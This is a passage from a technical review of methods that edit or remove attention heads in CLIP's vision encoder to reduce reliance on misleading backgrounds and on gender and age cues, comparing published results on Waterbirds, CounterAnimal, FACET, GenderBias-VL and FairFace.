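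The choice of heads cannot be the whole explanation, because the worst-group accuracy of the unedited ViT-H/14 also differs, at 37.2% in one paper and 50.3% in the other. Something else in the set-ups must differ, perhaps the wording of the prompts, the preparation of the images or the exact weights, since OpenCLIP offers several trained versions of the same architecture. Yeo and colleagues used "A photo of a [class]". Gandelsman and colleagues give "An image of a {class}" as an example template but do not state the wording for the birds. Rewording a prompt changes the text embeddings of both classes, which can move the threshold and change the accuracy of every group. The replacement value could matter for the same reason.

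Baseline accuracies differ even more across the wider literature. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which edits CLIP using features that a small auxiliary network learns from CLIP's activations, reports a Waterbirds baseline of 68.8% overall and 22.4% on the worst group. Comparing final accuracies across papers is therefore risky, and the gain within each paper is more informative.

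For ViT-L/14, three groups have published such a gain. Gandelsman and colleagues report 25.2 points, Gentile and colleagues 20.1 points with zeros as the replacement value, and Yeo and colleagues 17.3 points. Their starting accuracies are within four points of each other. The effect appears to be real, and its size depends on choices that the papers only partly document.

### Subjective labels, known cues and pasted birds

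Yeo and colleagues object that the labels are subjective, that evaluators may disagree about them, and that the work grows with the number of heads. Later researchers have used language models for part of this work. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) gave ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples and had it label the rest. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then judged how well each head's descriptions fit a single concept. This makes labelling faster and more repeatable, and it flags heads such as L20.H1, whose descriptions have little in common.

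Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because a label summarises which images make a head's contribution vary, not whether that variation pushes the score towards "waterbird" or "landbird". A head could respond strongly to the difference between Thailand and Spain and have almost no effect on this task, while a head with a mixed list could cause many of the errors. Each head's effect on errors can be measured directly, without having to label the heads.

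The method also requires the user to know the misleading cue in advance. Sagawa and colleagues designed Waterbirds so that the background would be misleading, so anyone using the dataset already knows the cue. With an unfamiliar collection of images, a user would first have to discover that the model relies on, say, the camera angle or a watermark, and would then need a head whose descriptions mention it. Methods that retrain the model can have similar requirements. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimise the loss on the worst group, which requires a background label for every training image. With early stopping, their ResNet-50 reached 86.0% on the worst group, compared with 72.9% for the edited ViT-L/14, but the two models differ too much to compare the methods alone. Removing heads requires only a guess about the cue and a set of descriptions, and no training images with group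 labels.

A user who knows the cue may still need it for other tasks. Yeo and colleagues point out that hand-labelling cannot distinguish a head that encodes the background from a head that encodes the association between the background and the type of bird. Removing the first kind of head erases knowledge of the background. When they used CLIP to classify the background instead of the bird, removing the heads that encode the background hurt accuracy much more than removing those that encode the association. Someone who searches a collection for "a landbird on the ocean" would want to keep the place heads. A user can store embeddings with and without the place heads and choose between them for each task.

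The images are also composites. A bird pasted onto a new scene may have visible edges or lighting that doesn't match, and CLIP may handle such pictures differently from ordinary photographs. The more important difference is probably that half of the Waterbirds test images show a bird in the wrong surroundings, which is presumably a much larger share than in nature.

The group accuracies allow a rough estimate of what this would do to the benefit. Assume equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and the same share of mismatches in both. In ViT-B/16, the edit lowers accuracy on the matched groups by 3.7 points on average and raises it on the mismatched groups by 15.0. If a share $m$ of the images is mismatched, the change in overall accuracy is

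$$15.0\,m-3.7\,(1-m)$$

which is positive only if $m$ is above about 20%. The corresponding limit for ViT-H/14 is also about 20%, and for ViT-L/14 it is between 2% and 3%. If 5% of the images were mismatched, as in the Waterbirds training set, the edit would cost ViT-B/16 about 2.8 points and ViT-H/14 about 2.2, while ViT-L/14 would gain about 0.5. This assumes that accuracy on pasted birds carries over to real photographs, which nobody has shown for this edit, and Yeo and colleagues found that removing the hand-labelled heads lowered accuracy on CounterAnimal, a test with animals in unusual habitats, in all three models.

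## Choosing heads by their effect on errors

Locate-Then-Correct, by Yeo and colleagues, uses CLIP's mistakes to find harmful heads, so nobody has to read descriptions of heads. The method collects images that CLIP misclassifies, measures which heads pushed the score towards the wrong class, and replaces their contributions with an average. It also strengthens the heads that recognise the right class. Yeo and colleagues published it in May 2025, and a version titled *Locate then Correct* appeared at ICML in 2026.

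### How Locate-Then-Correct finds and edits heads

The method starts from images with a known class and background, and keeps only those where the two conflict. In Waterbirds, these are the 240 images of landbirds on water or waterbirds on land. When a landbird is in front of a lake, a head that favours "landbird" has probably responded to the bird, and one that favours "waterbird" to the lake. When a waterbird is on a lake, a head that favours "waterbird" could be responding to either.

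Take an image $I$ of class $y$ and call the other class $\bar y$. The score of a head measures how far its contribution favours the right class:

$$s^{l,h}(I)=\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I),\;t_{y}-t_{\bar y}\rangle$$

where $t_y$ and $t_{\bar y}$ are the text embeddings of the two classes. In the invented example of the landbird on water, the bird head would score +0.4 and the place head −0.7. The search covers the last four layers of ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 and the last eight of ViT-H/14.

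Yeo and colleagues then separate the conflicting images that CLIP classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and average the heads' effects within each set. The heads that contribute most to wrong answers are candidates for deletion, and those that contribute most to right answers are candidates for strengthening. Comparing the two sets tends to cancel out heads that are prominent in both. They then drop heads whose contributions fall below a threshold.

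The method selects very few heads. In ViT-L/14 it deletes one, L23.H14, and strengthens L23.H2, the only class head in the paper's table for this model, although the text gives the number as two. Yeo and colleagues report that in the larger models a single head can account for more than half of the measured effect, 59% for errors and 58% for correct answers. Choosing heads is harder in ViT-B/16, where the main class head, L11.H5, is prominent for both errors and correct answers.

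A person reading TextSpan's descriptions would probably not have deleted L23.H14, because the head's top five descriptions mention dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, bikes and boats, but no places.

Deletion here means mean-ablation after the run, as in the earlier experiments. Strengthening is new. A language model gets the request to list the true visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and CLIP's text encoder turns its short answers into directions in the shared space. The method projects the class head's contribution onto these directions and adds the result back. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, this gives

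$$c' = c+\langle c,u\rangle\,u$$

which doubles the part of the contribution that lies along $u$ and leaves the rest alone. If that part was 0.3 it becomes 0.6, and if it was −0.2 it becomes −0.4. The edit therefore adds no information about the image. It makes the class head's evidence count for more against the other heads, whether that evidence is right or wrong, and in a head that responds to water it would amplify the water.

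### Most of the gain comes from strengthening

Yeo and colleagues tested deletion and strengthening separately, and applied both to random heads as a control. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent. RoboShot and Ortho-Cali are rival methods that edit whole embeddings.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Hand-labelled place heads deleted | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
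| RoboShot | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, deletion only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, strengthening only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

In ViT-L/14 the full method gains 30.1 points. Strengthening the class head alone gains 28.4, and then deleting L23.H14 adds only 1.7. Strengthening alone also gives 19.4 of the 21.0 points gained in ViT-H/14. Deletion matters more in ViT-B/16, where strengthening alone gives three quarters of the gain.

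The search is not clearly better than reading descriptions for choosing which heads to delete. Deleting the head it finds, with no other edit, scores 0.2 points higher than deleting the hand-labelled heads in ViT-B/16 and 1.8 points higher in ViT-H/14, but 10.0 points lower in ViT-L/14. One likely reason for the lower score is that several place heads in ViT-L/14 each carry some information about the background, and the method removes only one head.

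Yeo and colleagues' control on random heads lowers ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 15.2%. This is far more harmful than the random deletions in the 2023 experiment, where the best of five draws raised that accuracy by ten points. Yeo and colleagues do not report random strengthening on its own, but strengthening the wrong heads is the more probable cause of the drop, since random deletion does comparatively little damage elsewhere. Choosing the wrong heads to strengthen therefore probably does more harm than choosing the wrong heads to delete.

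The gain also depends on the phrases the language model supplies. Across three sets of phrases, worst-group accuracy averaged 73.6% for ViT-B/16, 74.4% for ViT-L/14 and 66.7% for ViT-H/14, with standard deviations of 0.5, 2.9 and 5.5 points. The main result for ViT-H/14, 71.3%, is 4.6 points above its average, so other phrases would probably give lower accuracy.

Overall accuracy rose from 72.3% to 84.1% in ViT-L/14, which suggests a real improvement. The improvement in ViT-B/16 is more doubtful. After the full edit, its overall accuracy is 74.6% and its worst-group accuracy is 73.3%, so its accuracy on landbirds on land can be at most about 79%, whether the overall figure weights the groups by size or equally. The unedited ViT-B/16 reached 96.1% on that group in Gandelsman and colleagues' run. Some of this model's gain on its worst group therefore seems to come from lower accuracy on its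 best one, and lowering the threshold for "landbird" or "waterbird" can have the same effect. Yeo and colleagues report that the score margins of matched and mismatched images both improved only for the two larger models.

### Editing the whole embedding instead

RoboShot and Ortho-Cali work without identifying which head a piece of information came from. RoboShot has a language model guess which concepts help with the task and which mislead, so the user does not need to know the misleading cue. RoboShot removes the misleading directions from the image embedding and strengthens the helpful ones. Removing a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the embedding $M$ to $M-\langle M,v\rangle v$.

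Ortho-Cali edits the text embeddings, using pairs of prompts that name the same class with opposite cues, such as a landbird with a land background and a landbird with a water background. It computes a matrix $Q$ that brings the two embeddings of each pair close together, and CLIP then uses $Q\,t$ in place of each class embedding $t$. Since $\langle M,Q\,t\rangle=\langle Q^{\top}M,t\rangle$, changing the image embedding $M$ to $Q^{\top}M$ would give the same class scores before CLIP divides by the embeddings' lengths. This method requires the user to name the cue.

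Both rival methods do better than deleting the hand-labelled place heads in ViT-L/14, by 8.7 and 11.5 points. A plausible explanation is that editing the whole embedding affects background information anywhere in the sum, including in the MLP terms and in heads without a place label. Results are mixed in the other models. RoboShot does worse than deleting the hand-labelled heads in ViT-B/16 and two points better in ViT-H/14. Ortho-Cali does better in ViT-B/16, but in ViT-H/14 it cuts worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 18.1% and overall accuracy from 69.5% to 41.9%.

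Strengthening depends more than deletion does on restricting the edit to selected heads. When Yeo and colleagues ran only RoboShot's strengthening step on the whole embedding of ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 45.2%, barely above the unedited 44.5%. Applying the same phrases only to the class heads gave 72.9%. In the other two models, strengthening the whole embedding lowered accuracy below the starting point. The whole embedding probably contains background evidence that overlaps with phrases about birds, so amplifying those directions also amplifies the evidence for water.

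The abstract of *Locate then Correct* claims a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over other methods that need no training, but the 2025 Waterbirds figures do not support this in general. The full method leads the best rival by 1.3 points in ViT-L/14, 5.2 in ViT-B/16 and 10.6 in ViT-H/14. Its lead over a rival exceeds 50% only in ViT-H/14, where Ortho-Cali falls to 18.1% and the full method reaches 71.3%.

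### The price of group labels

Locate-Then-Correct requires class and background labels for some images, and someone with those labels could instead train a classifier on CLIP's embeddings. Yeo and colleagues compared several small classifiers of this kind, leaving CLIP unchanged. The figures are percentages for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds.

| Method | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Locate-Then-Correct | 74.6 | 84.1 |
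| Ordinary classifier on the embeddings | 62.5 | 86.3 |
| Classifier that repeats the conflicting images | 81.6 | 90.9 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 89.3 |
| Repeated images and Locate-Then-Correct together | 89.6 | 92.6 |

The ordinary classifier has two layers and is trained to minimise the average error, so it learns the dataset's skew towards matching backgrounds. In ViT-B/16 its accuracy on the worst group is only 35.2%, below zero-shot CLIP. The third row is a variant of Just Train Twice, which shows the classifier the conflicting images about a hundred times as often. A contrastive adapter is a small two-layer network trained on top of the embeddings. The last two beat Locate-Then-Correct by 7 to 9 points on the worst group and by at least 5 points overall. Adding the head edits to the repeated-images classifier gave the best result in all three models, so the edits seem to remove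 something that training leaves in place.

In one test of how many labels the method needs, Yeo and colleagues replaced the true background labels with CLIP's own predictions. Worst-group accuracy was slightly better than with true labels in ViT-L/14 (75.5%) and ViT-H/14 (73.7%). In ViT-B/16 it was 61.8%, which is 11.5 points worse than with true labels and no better than with the hand-labelled heads. The user still has to know that the background is the cue in order to have CLIP predict it.

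When the search used all the images instead of only the conflicting ones, it found the same heads for ViT-L/14, but ViT-H/14 lost two points and ViT-B/16 dropped to 15%. In ViT-B/16, the search wrongly identified a head that drives errors as a class head and strengthened it. In the best case, a fifth of the labels was enough to find the same heads, which for Waterbirds would be 48 conflicting images. ViT-L/14 needed the fewest labels and ViT-B/16 the most.

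So the labels matter most for the smallest of the three models, whose heads mix bird and background most. For the larger ones, a few dozen labelled images or CLIP's own guesses may be enough to choose heads, though far too little to train a classifier reliably. A user who has thousands of labelled images and cares about only one task will get better results by training a classifier.

### Animals in unusual habitats

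Waterbirds has two classes and pasted birds. CounterAnimal has photographs of animals from 45 ImageNet classes in their usual habitats and in rare ones, such as a polar bear on snow and a polar bear on grass. Yeo and colleagues had CLIP choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes and reported these accuracies in per cent:

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
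| Hand-labelled place heads deleted | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| RoboShot | 53.5 | 65.8 | 72.1 |
| Ortho-Cali | 52.9 | 60.0 | 70.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

The paper calls these figures averages, but they appear to cover only the 5,926 photographs with rare habitats, the same number its list of datasets gives for the whole test set. It also reports a gap between usual and rare habitats. For each model, the accuracy and the gap add up to the same number in every row, within a rounding error of 0.1 (75.9 for ViT-B/16, 81.9 for ViT-L/14 and 87.4 for ViT-H/14). The gap must therefore be measured from a fixed reference, presumably the unedited model's accuracy on animals in their usual habitats.

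This makes the result for the hand-labelled heads worse than it first appears. The backgrounds in these photographs are misleading, so removing place information should help, but it lowers ViT-L/14's accuracy by 3.6 points. Even an unusual background probably rules out many wrong answers among the 1,000 classes. For example, a polar bear on grass is outdoors, which excludes toasters and bathtubs. The figures also do not cover how any of the edits affected accuracy on animals in their usual habitats, where a loss is more likely.

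Locate-Then-Correct is the only method that improved on the unedited model in all three cases, but the margins are small. The gain of 0.2 points in ViT-L/14 is about 12 photographs, and the gain of 1.1 points in ViT-H/14 is about 65. With more than two classes, Yeo and colleagues had to decide which pair the strengthening step should separate. For each of the 45 animals, they recorded the class that CLIP most often confuses it with, such as arctic fox for polar bear. For a new image, they look up CLIP's first guess in this list and strengthen the features that separate the two classes. The step can do nothing about a cue when the first guess leads to the wrong pair, because it then strengthens features that have little to do with the image.

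### Heads that hold the background and heads that hold the link

A head can make CLIP confuse a landbird with a waterbird without being the head that CLIP uses to recognise water. Yeo and colleagues tested this by repeating the search on Waterbirds with the model classifying the background instead of the bird. In ViT-B/16, the head that contributed most to the correct answers was L11.H6, whose descriptions mention the Namib Desert, Alaskan mountains and Monaco. The search based on bird errors had picked L10.H10, whose descriptions mention a lake with boats, farmland and a garden pond.

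Deleting the heads from the background search hurt background classification much more than deleting those from the error search. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the error search finds heads that encode the association between background and bird, and that the background itself is encoded elsewhere. As a further check, they asked CLIP to identify the bird and the background together, with prompts such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Deleting the association heads lowered accuracy on this task only slightly.

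The larger loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because the background search chose those heads for contributing most to background classification, so removing them should hurt that task most. The combined task is more informative because neither search optimised for it. It shows that the model can do without the association heads when it has to name the bird and the place separately, which is what an edit should achieve. However, heads that held a faint mixture of bird and background information would produce the same result, and the experiment cannot distinguish them from heads that store the link itself.

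Captions provide some independent support. Yeo and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each image, then used SHAP, a method that divides a score among the words of a text, to see which words each group of heads matched. In ViT-H/14, bird words had an importance of 35 and background words 7 for the class heads, compared with 18 and 25 for the association heads. The association heads' mixture of bird and background words fits the idea that they link the two. In ViT-L/14, however, TextSpan's descriptions of the association head are of objects and animals, not places, so the head that causes the errors seems to respond to different things in different models. For gender, both searches found the same heads, so class and association heads could not be told apart.

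A head's response to a cue does not prove that the model's answers depend on that head. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied a vision transformer for chest X-rays, in which one head in layer 8 concentrated its attention on annotations printed on the images. Its highest attention on a single patch was 2.8 times that of any other head. The head's behaviour changed when the researchers masked the annotations or painted them over, which confirmed that it responded to them. But when they removed the head, the model's diagnoses did not change significantly (p = 0.340), nor did they when all three such heads they had found were removed (p = 0.532). These results don't rule out an effect, but anyone who had chosen heads by where they attend would have expected a much larger one. Information about the annotations may reach the output by other routes, or it may never have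 mattered much to the diagnosis.

### Searching over all heads without naming a cue

The Attention Ablation Technique, which Lin and colleagues published in July 2025, needs only images with captions, not a cue, classes or group labels. It searches all layers, not just the last few, for the set of heads whose suppression most improves retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a text or the right text for an image. It suppresses a head by multiplying the head's attention to image patches by 0.1 while the model runs, so the search accounts for indirect effects, which Locate-Then-Correct ignores.

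ViT-B has 144 heads, so there are $2^{144}$ possible sets of heads, far too many to try. One version of the technique searches them with a genetic algorithm, which represents each set as a string of 144 ones and zeros. It starts with 48 strings and, for up to 100 generations, combines pairs of good strings and flips some digits at random. A string is good if, across 1,000 image-text pairs from the COCO collection of captioned photographs, captions are much more similar to their own images than to the most similar wrong images. The wrong images include those that unedited CLIP ranks highest and a random sample that changes every generation, so that the search cannot adapt to a fixed set of difficult cases.

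The other version uses gradient descent to learn a separate factor between 0 and 1 for each head, with CLIP's usual training objective and all other weights frozen. The factor for head $i$ is $\beta_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}(5\alpha_i)$, and each $\alpha_i$ starts at 1, so the heads start almost unchanged. For ViT-B on eight graphics cards, gradient descent takes two minutes and the genetic algorithm takes thirty. Lin and colleagues recommend the genetic algorithm for chips that cannot compute gradients.

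The results on COCO are consistent but modest. They measure mean recall, the average of how often the right image is among the top one, five and ten results:

| Model | Unedited | Genetic search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 58.9 | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| ViT-L | 63.7 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| ViT-H | 66.8 | 68.7 | 68.1 |

Good solutions usually suppress 30% to 40% of the heads, which would be about 43 to 58 in ViT-B. The gain did not depend much on the amount of data. With 100 pairs instead of 1,000, mean recall on the complete COCO collection rose by 1.0 point instead of 1.7. The heads found on COCO also improved retrieval on Flickr30k, another captioned photo set. When Lin and colleagues added 500 ImageNet pairs in the style of CLIP's class prompts, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and retrieval on COCO stayed almost as good as before. Recall improved more in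 Chinese versions of CLIP, by up to 11.1 points, and Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker embeddings have more to gain.

The edits lowered accuracy on images that look nothing like COCO's photographs. ReCoS is a retrieval benchmark with twelve parts, nine of natural images and three of what Lin and colleagues call non-natural ones, such as snippets of code and formulas on plain backgrounds. In ViT-B, the share of queries with the right image in first place rose from 74.8% to 77.4% on the natural parts and fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on the others. Nearly all of that loss comes from code, where accuracy fell from 27.7% to 20.3%, while the scores for numerical calculation and text translation moved by less than half a point. Gradient search also lost 2.7 points on numerical calculation. Lin and colleagues attribute the losses to how much these images differ from the ones they used in the search,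 and note that CLIP was already poor at tasks that require reasoning.

The word "detrimental", which they use for the suppressed heads, is therefore too strong. The heads are detrimental for matching captions to photographs, but some of them were presumably useful for code. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes pruning as specialising a general model rather than repairing a flawed one, which fits these results better. A user who suppresses 40% of the heads should test the edited model on every kind of image in the collection, not only on the kind that guided the search.

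*V-SEAM* (2025) applies a search of this type, combined with the logic of Locate-Then-Correct, to other vision-language models. It masks heads one at a time and measures how the probability of the answer changes. Heads count as positive if removing them lowers that probability most on correctly answered examples, and as negative if removing them raises it most on wrongly answered ones. The method then amplifies the positive heads and weakens the negative ones. It requires the correct answers but no background labels.

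### Ranking heads by how much background they use

In *CIGMA* (CVPR 2026), Maliha and Hougen rank heads by how much they make a model depend on the background. They use only correctly classified images. For each image, they search for a coarse 32-by-32 mask that keeps the model's prediction nearly unchanged when they cover everything outside it with a flat average colour. They treat the 35% of pixels with the highest mask values as the foreground.

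If $q_i$ is the model's probability distribution over the classes for image $i$, and $q_{i,-\text{bg}}$ is the distribution after the background has disappeared, then the background information gain is

$$\mathrm{BIG}_i=\mathrm{JS}(q_i,\,q_{i,-\text{bg}})$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Maliha and Hougen then set one head's weights to zero, compute the quantity again, and call the average decrease over $N$ images the head's score:

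$$\mathrm{CIGMA}(h)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathrm{BIG}_i-\mathrm{BIG}_i^{(-h)}\right)$$

They remove the 16 heads with the highest scores. The rankings are stable across three samples of images, with rank correlations of 0.92 or higher.

*CIGMA* reports accuracy gains of 7.6 to 24.8 points on three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet) for three models that combine an image encoder with a language model (InternVL2-26B, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-1.5-13B). Reliance on the background fell by 79.5% to 88.1%. On Waterbirds, InternVL2-26B's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.9% to 86.2% and its overall accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8%. These would be the largest gains from deleting heads alone, but Maliha and Hougen did not test CLIP's image embedding.

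Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with these results. When Maliha and Hougen removed only the selected heads in the early, middle or late layers, accuracy fell by an average of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 points, respectively. For those results to hold, removing all of the selected heads together would have to raise accuracy by at least 7.6 points. Reliance on the background ends at about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reduction of 80% to 88% means it started between about 0.34 and 0.58. But removing the three groups separately lowers it by only 0.068 in total. Interactions between heads could account for these differences, but they would have to be large, and the paper does not explain them.

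The mask marks the pixels that the model needs for its prediction, so if the model recognises a waterbird by the lake, the lake can end up in the foreground. The scoring also leaves out images that CLIP or any other model gets wrong, although those are the cases in which the background misleads the model.

Maliha and Hougen's method also needs many forward passes. By their own formula, an image encoder with 384 heads, such as ViT-L/14, needs 1,021 per image, about 250 of them for the mask search. They use 40% of the correctly classified training images, so the total approaches 400 passes over the whole training set if the model classifies nearly all of it correctly. They compare this computation to a small number of training epochs, which does not match the count. Locate-Then-Correct can score every late head from one run per image, because each head's contribution is already a separate term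 in CLIP's final sum.

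## Removing heads that carry gender, age or written text

Gender and age are harder to separate from the task than a background is. Most patches that show a lake do not show the bird, but CLIP has to infer gender and age from a person's face, hair and clothes, and the same patches may show the uniform that reveals the person's job. A single head can therefore carry both the misleading cue and the evidence for the right answer. Yeo and colleagues searched separately for heads that recognise the cue and heads that cause errors. For gender, unlike on Waterbirds, both searches found the same heads, which may be a sign of this overlap. Yeo and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because a background fills more of the image than the features that reveal a person's gender.

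Written text occupies its own region of the image, but a head that responds to it is useful when the words matter, for example in a search for a particular shop sign.

### Gender and age in 42 professions

FACET is a benchmark of photographs of people, labelled by profession, gender and age. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, took 25,416 of its images from 42 professions and had an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 choose among the 42 profession names for each. The model was right 64.3% of the time. Its answers differed significantly between men and women in 19 professions, and between age groups in seven. Doctors were among the worst cases. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

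To find the heads responsible, Yasser and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of five phrases for each profession and each demographic group, such as "Woman" and "Feminine face" for the female group. They also averaged each head's contributions over all images of a profession, then measured the cosine similarity between this average and the averaged text embeddings. A head became a candidate if, for at least one profession, its similarity to one demographic group exceeded its similarity to the next most similar group by a set margin, and its similarity to the profession itself passed a minimum threshold. The margin excludes heads that respond to all the groups alike.

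Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that reduced the gender disparity most without lowering accuracy. For gender, this left four heads: L21.H2, L21.H10, L22.H14 and L23.H4. They then replaced each head's contribution with its average over the evaluation images. As a control, they did the same to four random heads from the same layers (two from layer 21 and one each from layers 22 and 23) and repeated this ten times.

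They measure disparity with Cramér's V, which for two genders is

$$V=\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\chi^2$ measures how far the predictions for men and women depart from what one would expect if gender made no difference. V is 0 if both genders get the same mix of predictions, and 1 if the predictions for men and women never overlap.

| Edit | Accuracy (%) | V |
|---|---|---|
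| Gender: none | 64.30 | 0.381 |
| Gender: four selected heads averaged | 64.72 | 0.362 |
| Gender: four random heads averaged | 64.16 ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |
| Age: none | 64.30 | 0.224 |
| Age: three selected heads averaged | 64.50 | 0.222 |
| Age: three random heads averaged | 63.87 ± 0.45 | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

For gender, V falls by only 5% of its original value, but this is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random control. Accuracy rises by 0.42 points, or about 107 photographs, which is two standard deviations above the random average. The comparison favours the selected heads, because Yasser and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used for the final result, while each random set was tested only once. They acknowledge this circularity, which could explain the gain in accuracy but probably not a fall in V of this size.

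It is less clear what the overall V measures. Yasser and colleagues describe it as an average over the professions with significant disparities, but their five highest values for gender are 0.450, 0.399, 0.298, 0.279 and 0.255. A plain average over 19 professions could be at most about 0.28, which is below the reported 0.381. The overall figure may instead come from one table that pools all professions. In that case it would partly reflect the different jobs men and women have in the photographs, so even a perfect classifier would not bring it to zero.

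The results for single professions are easier to interpret. This table shows how the model classified 179 female and 180 male doctors, in per cent:

| Doctors and the model's answer | Unedited | L23.H4 averaged | All four averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, "doctor" | 13.4 | 26.3 | 29.6 |
| Women, "nurse" | 78.2 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Men, "doctor" | 37.2 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Men, "nurse" | 39.4 | 37.8 | 36.7 |

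Most of the improvement comes from L23.H4. Removing this one head doubles the share of female doctors that the model recognises and hardly changes the share of male doctors. For craftsmen, the edit raises accuracy from 31.6% to 41.1% for women and lowers it from 41.5% to 38.6% for men. Total accuracy on craftsmen falls slightly because there are almost four times as many men.

Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, the largest loss among the 19 professions with significant gender disparities. A head that links women to nursing helps when the woman is a nurse, just as water helps when the bird is a waterbird. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to fix it. Ablation confirms that a head carries gender information that affects the predictions, but removing the head can leave the model biased in a different direction.

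Yasser and colleagues found three candidate heads for age, L21.H5, L22.H4 and L23.H4, but removing them had almost no effect. Security guards had the largest age disparity, with 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older guards classified correctly. After the edit, V for guards rose from 0.238 to 0.247 and accuracy for older guards did not change, though with only 29 older guards a modest effect would be hard to detect. Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP spreads information about age over more heads, but leave open whether their selection method works less well for age. L23.H4 is also one of the gender heads, and removing the age heads reduced the gender disparity by 0.015, more than it reduced the age disparity.

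### GenderBias-VL and FairFace

GenderBias-VL contains generated images of men and women in each of 177 occupations, so the two can be compared within the same job without the imbalance of real photographs. Yeo and colleagues used 25 of the occupations to choose heads and the other 152 for testing. Group labels were easy to obtain here, because CLIP predicted gender correctly for 99% of the images, and the method performed as well with these predictions as with the true labels.

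Their measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over occupations. The table gives this gap in percentage points, first for the ten occupations where the unedited model had the largest gaps and then for all test occupations.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 / 16.3 | 54.7 / 12.9 | 67.7 / 15.2 |
| Hand-labelled gender heads deleted | 42.2 / 11.0 | 42.7 / 10.2 | 57.8 / 12.7 |
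| RoboShot | 65.2 / 18.3 | 52.6 / 14.0 | 65.1 / 16.4 |
| Ortho-Cali | 36.2 / 10.2 | 29.7 / 9.2 | 32.5 / 9.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 10.0 / 9.4 | 18.0 / 9.8 | 27.4 / 10.1 |

Locate-Then-Correct, which deletes the heads behind errors and strengthens those behind correct answers, leaves by far the smallest gender gaps in the ten occupations where these gaps were largest. Across all occupations it loses this lead, and Ortho-Cali, which edits the text embeddings, has slightly smaller gaps in the two larger models. The results for the ten worst occupations probably exaggerate every method's benefit, because these occupations have the largest gaps partly by chance, and even randomly shuffling the model's errors would tend to shrink them. In their main results, Yeo and colleagues also report the gaps without the accuracies, so a smaller gap could mean that the model got worse on the gender it used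 to favour.

RoboShot fails here, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that safeguards keep its language model from naming gender as a source of bias.

For image search, they measure the gender balance of the top $K$ results for a text query:

$$\mathrm{MaxSkew@}K=\max_{g}\;\log\frac{r_{g}}{1/|G|}$$

where $r_g$ is the share of the results that belong to group $g$ and $|G|$ is the number of groups. With two genders and natural logarithms, the measure is 0 for a balanced result and 0.69 if everyone in the results has the same gender. Papers usually multiply it by 100. For the top ten results over all GenderBias-VL occupations, Locate-Then-Correct reduced it from 29.9 to 21.9 in ViT-B/16, and deleting the hand-labelled heads reduced it to 23.3. The difference between the two methods was larger in ViT-L/14 (21.4 and 25.4, from 27.1).

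FairFace is a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. Yeo and colleagues searched it for prompts such as "A photo of a evil person", where neither gender fits better, and applied the heads they had chosen on GenderBias-VL without further tuning. They only deleted heads, since these queries have no correct class to strengthen. MaxSkew for the top 1,000 results was:

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
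|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 30.1 | 13.3 |
| Hand-labelled gender heads deleted | 16.8 | 26.2 | 13.9 |
| Ortho-Cali | 23.8 | 21.4 | 17.8 |
| Heads from the error search deleted | 16.8 | 26.2 | 12.0 |

In ViT-B/16, a skew of 31.3 means that about 68% of the results show one gender, and a skew of 16.8 means about 59%. In the two smaller models, deleting the hand-labelled heads gives the same figures as deleting the heads from the error search, presumably because both methods chose the same heads. Reading descriptions therefore works as well as measuring errors when a head's descriptions openly mention men and women. On Waterbirds, however, the error search chose a head in ViT-L/14 whose descriptions did not mention places. Deleting heads has little effect on gender skew in ViT-H/14, where it was already much smaller.

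### Concept Consistency Score

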